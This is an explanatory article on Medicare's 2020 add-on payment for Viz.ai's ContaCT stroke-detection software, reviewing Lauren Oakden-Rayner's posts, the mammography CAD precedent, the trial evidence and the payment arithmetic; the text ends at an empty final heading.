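# Lauren Oakden-Rayner's "The medical AI floodgates open" and Medicare payment for AI

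## Before September 2020: how Medicare pays hospitals, and the mammography precedent

In September 2020 the South Australian radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner published a post called *The Medical AI Floodgates Open, at a Cost of $1000 per Patient*. It was about the first AI software that Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, had agreed to pay for. Medicare would pay up to $1,040 per patient for ContaCT, a stroke-detection program from the company Viz.ai. Oakden-Rayner defended the decision because Viz.ai had shown that patients did better, but she cited older software for reading mammograms as a warning, since Medicare had paid for it on a large scale although it did not work.

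### One payment per hospital stay

CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets hospital payment rates in advance. According to its fact sheet *Fiscal Year (FY) 2021 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* (2020), a hospital receives a single payment for each case, based on the patient's diagnosis and the severity of the illness, rather than separate payments for each scan, drug and night in bed. The categories are called diagnosis-related groups, so the payment is known as a "DRG payment". The hospital keeps the difference if treatment costs less than the payment, and usually absorbs the loss if it costs more.

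This arrangement rewards hospitals for spending less, but it also penalises those that are first to buy expensive technology. CMS calculates DRG rates from past hospital data, which cannot reflect a device that reached the market last year. The New Technology Add-on Payment ("add-on payment") covers part of the extra cost for a limited time, and CMS does not cut other payments to fund it. For fiscal year 2021, which began in October 2020, CMS listed 24 eligible technologies and expected to spend about $874 million on them, more than twice the previous year's figure.

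To qualify, a technology had to be new, be too expensive for the ordinary DRG payment to be adequate, and bring a "substantial clinical improvement" over what doctors already had, according to the California Hospital Association's *FFY 2021 Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2020). Recent approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does not by itself make a product new. CMS turns down a product if an older one has been on sale for more than two or three years and the two work the same way, fall under the same DRG and treat the same kind of patient.

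Substantial clinical improvement is the test that matters most for ContaCT, and it is looser than the name suggests. A company can pass it by showing that its product helps patients fare better, for example through fewer deaths or complications or a faster recovery. It can also pass by showing that the product finds a disease earlier, if the earlier diagnosis affects how doctors manage the patient. CMS considers unpublished results, case studies, white papers and letters to the editor as well as clinical trials and journal articles. Outcome evidence, which shows that patients end up healthier and not just that software is accurate or care is faster, therefore strengthens an application but isn't strictly necessary.

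From fiscal 2021, a device no longer had to show substantial clinical improvement if the FDA had accepted it into its Breakthrough Devices Program and authorised it for sale. CMS treats such a device as new, though it must still meet the cost test. Viz.ai did not take this route, so it had to persuade CMS that ContaCT improved care.

An add-on payment lasts two or three years. CMS generally grants the last year only if the third anniversary of the product's arrival on the US market falls in the second half of the fiscal year. By the time the add-on payment ends, the DRG rates should include the technology's costs.

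The amount follows from a short formula:

add-on payment = 65% × the smaller of (a) the cost of the technology and (b) the cost of the stay minus the DRG payment

If the stay costs no more than the DRG payment, Medicare adds nothing. In an invented example, the DRG payment is $20,000 and the hospital uses a $2,000 device. If the stay costs $21,000, Medicare adds 65% of the $1,000 overrun, or $650, which leaves the hospital $350 short. If the patient also catches pneumonia and the stay costs $26,000, 65% of the overrun is $3,900, but Medicare adds only $1,300 because the add-on is capped at 65% of the device's price.

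So the add-on reduces a hospital's loss without creating a profit, as long as CMS has the cost of the technology right. That cost is fairly easy to determine for an implant with a set price. But Viz.ai sold its software by yearly subscription, so the cost per patient depended on how many patients a hospital scanned.

### Stroke, and what ContaCT does

Most strokes happen because a clot blocks an artery that feeds the brain. In a large vessel occlusion, the clot sits in one of the brain's large arteries and reduces blood flow to a wide area of tissue. Some of that tissue survives for a time on blood from neighbouring vessels, and doctors can save it if they reopen the artery soon enough. Any delay makes the permanent injury larger.

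A specialist called a neurointerventionalist can remove such a clot by thrombectomy, which involves threading a catheter through the arteries to the blockage and pulling the clot out. Few hospitals can offer this. The large stroke centres that do are the hubs of regional networks, and the smaller hospitals that send patients to them are the spokes. A patient who arrives at a spoke hospital first needs a CT angiogram, a scan with injected dye that shows the blood vessels. Usually, a general radiologist reads the scan, someone contacts the specialist, and the hospitals arrange a transfer. Each step can add minutes of delay, and the scan may have to wait in the radiologist's queue.

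ContaCT, which Viz.ai later renamed Viz LVO, is a deep learning program that learned to recognise blockages from many example scans. It analyses the CT angiogram and, if it detects a likely blockage, alerts the specialist directly, before the radiologist has reported. The radiologist still reads the scan, so a patient whose clot the software misses gets the care that the hospital would have given anyway. Oakden-Rayner thought this feature was crucial and hard to copy in other uses.

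The FDA cleared ContaCT in early 2018. Oakden-Rayner notes that dozens of startups were then producing purely diagnostic programs, and that software that only sorted urgent cases from the rest was unusual. Such software also needs a different kind of proof. ContaCT can help patients only by getting them treated sooner, so its accuracy in detecting clots means little unless specialists act faster and patients do better as a result.

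### Mammography CAD

Radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms during their own reading, not before it. The software marked spots that might be cancer, and the radiologist decided what to do about each one. The FDA approved the first system, R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000, in 1998. According to *Expanding Horizons*, a review of AI in breast imaging, the machine scanned X-ray film with a laser and ran two algorithms on the digital copy. One searched for calcifications, defined as at least three sufficiently bright spots, and the other for masses with lines radiating from the centre. The system was trained on only several hundred cases and took about six minutes per examination.

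Radiologists were slow to adopt CAD. Then, in 2000, Congress passed a law requiring Medicare to pay extra when a clinic used it. The extra payment was $15 per examination, according to *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Oakden-Rayner mentions a lobbying effort led by Anna Eshoo, a member of Congress from Silicon Valley. The law required the payment only from April to December 2001, as CMS noted in the Federal Register (2016), but the agency chose to keep paying. The fee was $19.13 from March 2003, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003), and roughly $7 by 2015, so the "about $10" in Oakden-Rayner's post is a fair round figure.

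This was fee-for-service, payment for each service delivered whatever its result. A clinic that used CAD earned more from every mammogram, and nobody had to show a substantial clinical improvement first. In a 2015 study, the radiologist Constance Lehman and colleagues reported that fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms involved CAD in 2001. By 2008 the share among Medicare patients was 74%, and by 2012 about 83% of screening mammograms in a large group of registries were digital and read with CAD. Elmore and Lee (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, report that more than 92% of US imaging facilities were using it by 2016. By these figures, Oakden-Rayner's claim that CAD covered "almost every" American screening mammogram within a decade is a slight overstatement.

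It is harder to tell how much of the rise was due to the fee, because clinics were replacing film with digital machines in the same years, and the software can analyse a digital image without a laser scanner. Oakden-Rayner's other evidence is that outside the United States, nobody paid for CAD and hardly anyone used it. The comparison would be telling, but Oakden-Rayner concedes never having found exact figures.

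CAD had looked good in early reader studies, in which radiologists interpret a specially prepared set of scans. Christoph Lee, a radiologist at the University of Washington, has explained why those results were misleading. A set of 240 scans might include 100 cancers, Lee said in UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI’s benefit*, whereas real screening finds about five in every 1,000. Radiologists who know that the set contains many cancers become more alert than usual. Reader studies also provide little information about false alarms, which affect a large number of healthy women in real screening.

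Lehman and colleagues studied ordinary practice instead. They took digital screening mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, and used cancer registries to identify the women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. The data covered 323,973 women aged 40 to 89 and 3,159 cancers. They adjusted the comparison for age, race or ethnicity, time since the last mammogram, year and registry.

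| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that the reading caught) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity (share of cancer-free examinations read as negative) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Oakden-Rayner gives the size of this study as "~500,000 patients", but that is the number of examinations read with CAD. The study included about 324,000 patients, with and without CAD. This error does not affect the argument.

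The overall difference in sensitivity is small enough to be due to chance. The gap in the last row is larger and statistically significant, and it could mean that radiologists relaxed when the software marked nothing. But it comes from a subgroup, and Lehman and colleagues advised caution about it. They did find more ductal carcinoma in situ with CAD (1.2 cases per 1,000 examinations against 0.9), but no matching increase in invasive cancers. Ductal carcinoma in situ is a very early cancer confined to the milk ducts, and in some women it would never have caused harm.

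The study did not assign women to CAD at random, and clinics may have used CAD more on difficult cases, which would make it look worse than it was. The study also measured detection rather than deaths, so it isn't outcome evidence in the full sense. But CAD's whole purpose was to help radiologists detect cancer, so finding no improvement in detection across more than 600,000 examinations makes a later benefit, such as fewer deaths, unlikely. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, even on the most optimistic estimate, CAD would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women and make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks in the process.

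The evidence on false positives is mixed. UCLA Health's *Jonsson Comprehensive Cancer Center researcher urges caution on AI in mammography* quotes Elmore and Lee as writing that CAD raised the false-positive rate, but in the Lehman data specificity was practically the same with and without CAD. The evidence for an increase comes more from older studies, including a 2008 pooled analysis of ten studies, which found that CAD led to more women being called back for further tests with no significant gain in cancers detected.

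The widely repeated cost estimate of over $400 million a year also comes from Lehman and colleagues. Americans had about 38.8 million mammograms a year. If 80% were for screening and 83% of those involved CAD, CAD was used in nearly 26 million examinations. Medicare paid roughly $7 per examination for CAD, and many private insurers paid more than $20. The estimate therefore includes spending by private insurers as well as Medicare. Even if Medicare had paid for all of those examinations, its bill at $7 each would have been about $180 million a year. Oakden-Rayner's guess that Medicare spent "hundreds of millions (billions?)" on CAD is plausible only as a total over many years, which seems to be the intended meaning.

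Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, wrote a commentary to accompany the 2015 study, and The Hospitalist published an adapted version as *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*. CMS took a milder step. From January 2017, new billing codes covered the mammogram and CAD together, so clinics could no longer bill for CAD separately. CMS explained in the Federal Register that the new value for the physician's work equalled the old mammogram value plus the old CAD value. For equipment and overheads, CMS carried over the existing values for digital mammography. This reduced the payment for CAD but did not eliminate it. AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?* found that the total fee for a screening examination was lower without the separate CAD payment.

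Some accounts, including UCLA Health's, date the end of Medicare payment to 2018, probably because Medicare's computer systems could not process the new codes in 2017. Medicare applied the new rules under the old code numbers for that year. HHS, the US health department, told clinics to use the new numbers from January 1, 2018.

Fenton had asked whether the country should stop spending one in every 10,000 health-care dollars on a failed technology. Oakden-Rayner answered in a footnote to the 2020 post, "we still do". That was right in the sense that the price of every mammogram still included part of the CAD fee. But the bonus clinics earned for using CAD, the incentive that worried Oakden-Rayner, had ended more than three years earlier.

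Elmore and Lee want Medicare to tie payment for newer AI to better patient outcomes rather than to technical performance in artificial settings. They also want large screening studies that follow women for years through cancer registries. But after a five-year test, the algorithm may already be out of date, according to the UW Medicine article.

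## September 2020: what the post argued, and the evidence on stroke

By 2020, most medical AI companies could not find buyers, although Oakden-Rayner was confident that deep learning worked and that medicine had many uses for it. Mammography CAD, by contrast, had sold well without working. Some people in medical AI expected startups to run out of capital and feared an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding.

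Oakden-Rayner attributed this to how hospitals buy technology. A chief information officer usually makes the decision and needs the purchase to earn or save money. Developers had mostly worked on diagnostic accuracy and on saving lives, but a hospital doesn't necessarily earn more by improving either. With reimbursement, a government or an insurer pays the hospital for using a tool, so the hospital recovers what it spent on the tool, and possibly more.

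Oakden-Rayner concluded from the spread of CAD under Medicare's fee that financial incentives are "powerful and dangerous". If payment can spread a useless tool as easily as a useful one, the proof a payer requires before paying matters a great deal, though Oakden-Rayner does not state this implication in the post.

Oakden-Rayner approved of Medicare's decision in this respect, because Viz.ai had reported patient outcomes as well as the software's speed. She wrote that the company "actually did the thing I always harp on about". In her view, there was finally evidence that a radiology AI system had improved patients' health.

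The post's account of hospitals' motives is a little too stark. Because a DRG payment is fixed, a hospital saves money when patients go home sooner, so software that shortens stays could pay for itself without an add-on. In its press release, *Viz.ai Granted Medicare New Technology Add-on Payment (NTAP)* (2020), Viz.ai claimed better financial as well as clinical outcomes, including shorter stays and more procedures.

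The decision surprised Oakden-Rayner, who had expected payment for AI to be years away and to start with mammography. She predicted that a clear route to revenue would steady the market, and that payments for less restricted tasks might follow soon. But she thought wide adoption might depend on the results of a larger trial.

### From unproven software to harmed patients

The only harm that the 2020 post attributes to CAD is wasted money. Oakden-Rayner had made the connection with patient safety in a 2018 blog post, which argued that AI could now cause medical disasters and drew a comparison with thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. The 2018 post argued that the danger would grow as software took on more complex work. It ranked programs that process images as the least risky, followed by triage programs that reorder a doctor's queue, programs that diagnose without a doctor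 and, as the most risky, programs that predict a patient's future.

CAD was at the less ambitious end of that scale, and its extra recalls and missed cancers were a warning. Meanwhile, the FDA had approved a program from IDx that screens for eye disease and decides whether to refer patients without a clinician's involvement. Oakden-Rayner complained that regulators were not worried enough. Once regulators allow a company to sell a product, a payer can determine how many patients encounter it.

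*Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon) gives two reasons why good test results can mislead: the laboratory effect, in which doctors behave differently in a study than at work, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), calls the resulting shortfall in practice the "implementation gap" and suggests that CAD may have harmed patients. A randomised trial of software in actual use leaves little room for such a gap because it measures what happens to patients, but these trials are slow, expensive and commercially risky.

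Oakden-Rayner saw "no obvious risk" in ContaCT, because the radiologist still reads every scan. The American College of Radiology's November 2020 article, *CMS' New Technology Add-On Payment Ruling*, says the system works for the same reason.

But the fallback is only as good as before if doctors don't change their behaviour. A team that expects an alert for every large clot might be reassured when none arrives and move more slowly. Something similar may have happened with CAD, but for ContaCT it is only a possibility.

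### What Viz.ai gave CMS

Viz.ai formally claimed that ContaCT leads to earlier diagnosis. The company submitted 19 articles, according to the California Hospital Association. Nine were randomised trials, but CMS pointed out that these tested stroke treatments, not the time between scan and treatment. It also noted that the guideline and the systematic review confirmed that stroke care is urgent but did not show how ContaCT contributed to that care. CMS was therefore concerned that the evidence did not show a substantial improvement from notifying specialists sooner.

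There was much less evidence on ContaCT itself. Oakden-Rayner, who recommended reading CMS's 40 pages on the decision, reported faster notification of the specialist, faster transfer to the larger hospital, faster treatment and better scores on two scales. The modified Rankin scale (mRS) grades disability from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. The NIH Stroke Scale (NIHSS) grades the severity of a stroke from 0 to 42, using tests of functions such as speech, vision and movement.

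| What Viz.ai measured | Patients | Result with ContaCT |
|---|---|---|
| mRS at discharge and after 90 days, NIHSS on day 5 | 43 | Better scores |
| Time to the start of thrombectomy at three more sites | About 80 | Shorter than for controls |
| Time to notification of the specialist in routine use | Almost 5,000 | Same as in the original study |

The results in the first row closely match those of a study at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York of 42 patients who had transferred from a spoke hospital to a hub for thrombectomy. Doctors compared patients from October 2018 to March 2019, before Mount Sinai introduced the software, with patients from the same months a year later. The median time from arrival to notification fell from 36 minutes to 21.5. Median disability at discharge and after 90 days was significantly lower, and so was stroke severity on day 5. The median time to thrombectomy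 fell by 20 minutes, but that difference could be due to chance. The share of patients with a good outcome, meaning an mRS of 2 or less, did not differ significantly either.

A benefit large enough to see among only 42 patients is far larger than one would expect from starting treatment 20 minutes sooner. Luck or other changes at Mount Sinai during the year may explain part of it. Oakden-Rayner was right that Viz.ai had evidence on outcomes, but that evidence was weak.

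CMS was also unsure whether software could count as new, since an algorithm might only imitate what people already do. According to the California Hospital Association, Viz.ai replied that CMS should not use human intelligence as a comparison because it is not a technology the FDA has approved or cleared. CMS accepted that no cleared product did the same job. It did not decide how to judge other AI programs, or whether an update could make an old one new again.

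Viz.ai argued that ContaCT's mistakes do no harm, since the radiologist's reading covers the misses and a false alarm only means that a specialist looks at a scan early. This argument is about safety and doesn't show whether patients benefit. Viz.ai also sent CMS more information on patient benefit, and CMS concluded that ContaCT was a substantial clinical improvement.

CMS applied the test strictly enough to reject an oxygen therapy for heart attacks in the same rule, because the data did not sufficiently link the therapy to fewer deaths or less heart failure. One likely reason ContaCT passed is that a diagnostic product can qualify by speeding up diagnosis, whereas a treatment has to make patients better. If so, ContaCT might have passed without the disability scores that impressed Oakden-Rayner, and its approval doesn't prove that Medicare insisted on outcome evidence.

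### Two objections

Some critics on Twitter argued that the time saving had little to do with AI, because a hospital could skip the general radiologist and send every scan to the specialist. Oakden-Rayner replied that there are too few specialists. South Australia had four for 1.7 million people. The United States had an estimated 200 to 400, according to rather old figures, and more than a million stroke admissions a year. According to Viz.ai, ContaCT detects about 90% of blockages and excludes about 90% of the patients who don't have one. Oakden-Rayner took this to mean that specialists would review 100,000 scans a year instead of a million.

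That sum leaves out the patients who do have a blockage. Suppose that 10% of the million scans show one:

| | Scans | Alerts | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage | 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 (missed) |
| No blockage | 900,000 | 90,000 (false alarms) | 810,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 180,000 | 820,000 |

Specialists would get 180,000 alerts, half of them false. In general, if *p* is the share of scans with a blockage, the share that triggers an alert is

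0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

so the figure of 100,000 would be right only if nobody had a blockage at all. The assumption of 10% is realistic. In a large set of American telemedicine cases from 2021 and 2022, neurologists suspected a large vessel occlusion in 11% to 13% of patients who had the relevant scans.

Oakden-Rayner's reply still holds after the correction. A million scans a year, divided among 200 to 400 specialists, would be 7 to 14 per specialist every day, while 180,000 alerts would be one to three. The 10,000 missed patients would still depend on the radiologist.

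The number of misses may be higher, because the 90% figure doesn't cover every large clot. The American College of Radiology reports it as Viz.ai's accuracy for "proximal anterior circulation" clots, which sit near the start of the arteries supplying the front and middle of the brain. In a later trial in Houston, more than a quarter of the thrombectomy patients had clots further along those arteries or at the back of the brain.

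The other objection was that the sample was small. Oakden-Rayner, who normally makes this criticism herself, pointed to the 80 extra patients and the database of almost 5,000. Both are useful evidence that ContaCT saves time outside the original study, but neither adds evidence on disability, where the sample remained at 43. Oakden-Rayner would have preferred to see a larger study before Medicare began paying, but was not shocked that CMS went ahead. The American College of Radiology also called for large multicentre studies to establish what the software does for patients.

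### Studies since the decision

The strongest later evidence is a randomised trial of Viz.ai's software at four large stroke centres in the Houston area. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial, which ran from January 2021 to February 2022. The researchers activated the software at one hospital after another, about six weeks apart, rather than randomising individual patients, which might have left doctors unsure in an emergency whether to expect an alert. The order was random, except that the university hospital went last because it had many trainees to prepare.

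This "stepped-wedge" design addresses a weakness of most studies of ContaCT, which compare a hospital's patients before and after it installed the software. Stroke centres are always trying to speed up treatment, partly because their accreditation depends on it, so later patients may do better even without the software. Staggering the start dates makes it easier to separate the software's effect from that trend.

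| | Before activation (140 patients) | After activation (103 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to start of thrombectomy | 100 minutes | 88 minutes |
| Median time from CT scan to start of thrombectomy | 85 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Median hospital stay | 7 days | 6 days |
| Functionally independent after 90 days (mRS 0 to 2) | 32% | 42% |
| Died | 31% | 13% |

After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, thrombectomy started 11.2 minutes sooner (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2 minutes). Most of the gain came after the CT scan, when one would expect ContaCT to help. When Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues also adjusted for the month of treatment, the estimate hardly changed, but the interval widened to half a minute to 22 minutes.

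The effect on disability remains unknown. The difference in independence could easily be due to chance. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.3, with a confidence interval of 0.42 to 4.0, so the data are compatible with anything from less than half to four times the odds of independence. The trial was too small to answer this question. If 11 minutes raised the share of independent patients from 32% to 35%, researchers would need nearly 4,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

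The fall in deaths is statistically significant, but 11 minutes can hardly explain a drop from 31% to 13%. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues had no clear explanation. After the software was activated, fewer patients had clots in the internal carotid artery and fewer had serious bleeding in the brain, though both differences could be due to chance. The later patients also had slightly less brain damage on their first CT scan. It would be unwise to credit the software with saving these lives until another trial finds the same effect.

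The Houston results also bear on the objection that AI is not what saves the time. The hospitals received a package of automatic alerts, scans on doctors' phones and group messaging, and Viz.ai's staff spent two days at each site training people to use it. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues thought messaging may have helped teams work in parallel, and staff may have worked faster because colleagues could see the alerts and discussions. Since neither effect requires AI, measuring what the AI adds would require comparing the same app with and without automatic detection.

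The trial excluded patients transferred from other hospitals, for whom ContaCT might save the most time. Studies of transfers report larger gains. Sheth (2023), in *Effect Of Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection On Door-in-door-out Times*, found that smaller stroke centres transferred patients more than 30 minutes faster with the software. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a review from January 2026, describes a before-and-after study by Field and colleagues of 262 thrombectomy patients. In that study, transfers from spoke hospitals that had adopted the software became 37 minutes faster, and treatment at the hub began 15 minutes sooner after arrival.

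The telemedicine cases mentioned above allow a comparison between hospitals with and without Viz.ai's software in the same period. They include 14,116 stroke consultations at 166 hospitals, and the same group of remote neurologists covered both kinds of hospital. At hospitals with the software, the neurologists first spoke to a thrombectomy specialist a median of 50 minutes after the patient arrived, compared with 89.5 minutes at hospitals without it. Only the group with the software included any of the most advanced stroke centres, but the gap was still 33 minutes among hospitals that could not perform thrombectomy.

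Specialists at the hospitals with the software accepted 42% of patients with suspected blockages for thrombectomy, compared with 50% at other hospitals. Perhaps better images on their phones helped them rule out unsuitable patients. The data don't include patients' outcomes, so it's impossible to tell whether the specialists were right to accept fewer.

More recent studies again focus on speed. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 84 patients treated before one urban hospital adopted ContaCT with 138 treated afterwards, and found that thrombectomy began sooner after arrival. One author works for Viz.ai, and the hospital may have become faster for other reasons over the four years of the study. AuntMinnie's *Viz.ai highlights study results presented at ISC 2026* reports that a small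 Californian stroke centre cut the time before transfer from 202 minutes to 113. But the centre had combined the software with standard transfer protocols and a partnership with a larger centre, and either could account for much of the change.

The larger study Oakden-Rayner was waiting for was probably Viz.ai's own. The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *SYNCHRONISE*, describes a non-randomised comparison of 600 patients before and after hospitals adopted the software. The company registered the study in October 2020 and completed it at three sites in April 2023, according to the trial database Syfrah (2020). Both of its primary measures were of time. The results do not seem to have appeared in a journal.

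A hospital in Torrance, California, had planned a 500-patient randomised trial to start in December 2019. The trial's status is unknown, and its record shows no update since October 2019 (Syfrah, 2019).

Medicare's decision may have made such trials harder to run. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues gave the add-on payment as one reason not to withhold the software from Houston patients for long, and described the payment as recognition of improved patient outcomes. The direct evidence for those outcomes still came from the 43 patients in Viz.ai's application.

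## Late September 2020 to 2022: what the $1,040 meant, and the responses

Medicare's price caused more controversy than Viz.ai's evidence did. AI models cost almost nothing to run, but Medicare would pay up to $1,040 per patient, roughly what Oakden-Rayner thought the CT scan itself cost. The first post explained that the amount came from Viz.ai's yearly subscription, which CMS had to convert into a cost per patient.

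In CMS's example, a hospital pays $25,000 a year for ContaCT. That comes to $1,000 per patient with 25 patients, or $50 with 500, a number Oakden-Rayner thought much more likely. But CMS seemed to fix the payment for a year at a time, so until the first revision, a hospital that used ContaCT 1,000 times might collect a million dollars for a $25,000 subscription. Oakden-Rayner wasn't sure whether any safeguard would prevent this.

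The cap suggests that CMS expected very low volumes. The $1,040 is 65% of the technology's cost, which implies a cost of $1,600 per patient. A $25,000 subscription costs that much per patient only if a hospital has about 16 patients a year.

### From 6,300 suspected strokes to 142 payments

Oakden-Rayner then interviewed Chris Mansi, Viz.ai's co-founder and chief executive, and published a follow-up on September 24, *It's complicated. A deep dive into the Viz/Medicare AI reimbursement model*. Large stroke centres were scanning more than 5,000 suspected strokes a year, which at $1,000 each would bring in $5 million. Medicare data from Mansi showed why a hospital would receive far less:

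| At a large stroke centre | Patients |
|---|---|
| Suspected strokes | 6,300 |
| Had the CT angiogram that ContaCT analyses | about 4,000 |
| Of these, covered by Medicare | about 2,000 |
| Of these, admitted as inpatients | about 1,000 |
| Of these, qualified for the add-on | 142 |

At the maximum of $1,040 each, 142 add-ons come to about $148,000, or $37 for each of the 4,000 scans. Hospitals often receive less than the maximum, so $37 is an upper limit. Oakden-Rayner put the average at $30 to $80 per patient scanned. The higher figure presumably applies to spoke hospitals, since Mansi's data suggested that a spoke could collect about half as much as the hub from a sixth of the scans.

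Most of the admitted patients drop out at the last step because their stays don't cost more than the DRG payment. CMS counts the extra money it gives to teaching hospitals and hospitals with many low-income patients as part of that payment, according to a summary of the rule by Health Policy Alternatives (2020). That makes it harder for a large teaching hospital to show a loss.

The naive estimate was therefore more than 30 times too high, but a hub could still profit from the software, collecting up to six times the $25,000 subscription in this example. To break even, it would need 25 payments at the cap, or about 700 scans at this hub's rate, rather than the 25 the first post suggested. Oakden-Rayner called the true subscription price "pretty irrelevant", although some people on Twitter thought it was higher than $25,000. But the price matters a lot in this example, because at $150,000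 a year the hub would make a small loss on the add-on.

There was also no yearly limit on what one hospital could collect, as Erik Ridley reported in AuntMinnie's *Will Medicare reimbursement propel radiology AI market?* (2020). The American College of Radiology suggested in its November 2020 article that payments would shrink as a hospital's total approached the subscription fee, but this seems to be a misunderstanding. The safeguards were CMS's yearly review and the requirement that the hospital lose money on the stay.

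Ridley also reported that Viz.ai expected about half of the Medicare patients whose scans ContaCT analysed to qualify. That is hard to reconcile with Mansi's data, since only 142 of 2,000 (7%) qualified in the large-hospital example. Half of the Medicare patients in that example became inpatients, so the company may have counted admissions and left out the requirement that the hospital lose money on the stay. Higher rates at spoke hospitals can't explain the whole gap. If a spoke had half the hub's payments, a sixth of its scans and the same share of Medicare patients, only about one in five of those patients would qualify.

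### Why thrombectomy could be worth more than the add-on

Medicare generally pays more for surgical stays than for medical ones, and it counts thrombectomy as surgery. A hospital that removes the clot therefore gets a larger DRG payment, which makes it more likely to cover its costs and less likely to receive the add-on. Without thrombectomy, the DRG payment is smaller, and the patient tends to do worse and stay longer.

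In one invented example, a patient has no thrombectomy, the DRG payment is $10,000 and the stay costs $16,000. Medicare adds $1,040, and the hospital still loses $4,960. In another, a patient has a thrombectomy, the DRG payment is $30,000 and the stay costs $28,000. Medicare adds nothing, but the hospital makes $2,000. Oakden-Rayner called the add-on "something of a consolation prize". The payment formula also makes Medicare more likely to pay extra for ContaCT when the patient does not get the treatment that the software is meant to speed up.

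For a hub, then, the software's main financial benefit may be additional thrombectomies. Mansi said thrombectomy rates had risen by 50–60% at large hubs using ContaCT. If each additional procedure left a hospital $5,000 better off (again an invented figure), 30 of them would be worth as much as a year of add-on payments.

Oakden-Rayner told readers to take Mansi's figures with "as big a grain of salt as you would like". The follow-up does not include a comparison with hospitals that lacked the software. Thrombectomy was also becoming more common anyway, after trials published in 2018 showed that some patients benefit from later treatment. In the telemedicine cases from 2021 and 2022, specialists at hospitals with the software accepted a smaller share of suspected blockages for thrombectomy. The total number of procedures could still have risen if the specialists heard about more patients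 in time.

Mansi also said that 500 US hospitals were already using ContaCT without the add-on. If that is right, hospitals did not need a special payment to adopt the software, contrary to what the first post suggests. Oakden-Rayner recognised this and suggested that Medicare's approval might be an endorsement of startups that were already viable. The figure is still consistent with the broader claim that hospitals buy what makes them money, since many may have expected to earn more from thrombectomies, and some may have anticipated the add-on, which Viz.ai spent two years pursuing.

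Medicare's payment may well have increased hospitals' use of AI stroke detection, but later data from Vizient, a group purchasing organisation, can't show by how much. According to AuntMinnie, 63 of Vizient's member hospitals used the billing code for this software in the last quarter of 2020, when the add-on began, and 130 used it in the second quarter of 2021. The number of procedures with that code rose from 1,797 to 4,811. Vizient credited the Medicare payment. However, a hospital has little reason to enter a code before it can earn money by doing so, and some of these hospitals were probably using such software already.

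### Payment by volume and the race to the bottom

One of Oakden-Rayner's two worries about applying this funding model to other AI was that it rewards hospitals for using the software often, whether or not patients benefit. She was less concerned about ContaCT itself because there was "pretty good evidence" that faster treatment saves money, with each minute of delay before thrombectomy costing an estimated $1,059.

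Mansi told Ridley that each minute of delay cost the insurer about $1,059 and that the software saved 66 minutes on average. These figures imply savings of nearly $70,000 per patient. But according to *Acute Impact on Patient Outcomes* (2021), an article on Viz.ai's website, the $1,059 is a loss of "net monetary benefit". This measure puts a dollar value on patients' health and subtracts the cost of care, so much of the loss isn't a cost to the insurer. The $1,059 also applies only to patients who have a thrombectomy. And the Houston trial found that the software saved only 11 minutes in patients who had not been transferred.

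The payment gives hospitals little reason to overuse ContaCT, because a hospital would not order an unnecessary scan costing about $1,000 to receive an average of $37 per scan.

The incentive is more direct for IDx's eye-disease program, because a clinic would receive a fee for every eligible test, much as clinics once earned a fee for every mammogram they read with CAD. CMS was then proposing to pay $11 to $34 for each use. A fair comparison spreads ContaCT's payments over every Medicare patient scanned, which gives at most $74 per patient at the large hospital. That is about two to seven times the IDx fee, while $1,040 is 30 to 95 times the fee.

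The other worry was about yearly repricing. As Oakden-Rayner understood the plan, CMS would work out the average number of patients per subscription each year and divide the subscription price by it. If *S* is the price, *N* is the average number of patients and *n* is the number at a particular hospital, then

the hospital's yearly payment = *n* × *S* / *N*

A hospital with fewer patients than average can't recover its subscription fee. Suppose one hospital has 25 patients, another has 475 and each pays $25,000. The average is 250, so the payment is $100 per patient. The small hospital gets back $2,500 and the large one $47,500. The 65% limit and the requirement that the stay lose money would reduce both sums.

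As more large hospitals subscribe, the average rises and the payment per patient falls. The developer can keep its price and lose small customers, or cut the price. But a lower price also reduces the next year's payment, so the small hospital in the example would still recover only a tenth of its subscription. Oakden-Rayner agreed with a Twitter user that this could start a "race to the bottom". The developer might instead sell cheap basic subscriptions to small hospitals, which she regarded as effectively payment per use.

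Oakden-Rayner thought Viz.ai itself would probably avoid the problem, because spoke hospitals have more loss-making patients and so receive more per scan. CMS renewed the add-on in 2021 without lowering the cap. The Vizient hospitals that used the code averaged 37 procedures in the second quarter of 2021, a rate of 148 a year. A $25,000 subscription spread over 148 patients costs $169 per patient, which would have meant a cap of about $110. Either the true price was much higher, or CMS based its estimate on hospitals with far fewer patients.

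### Responses to the decision

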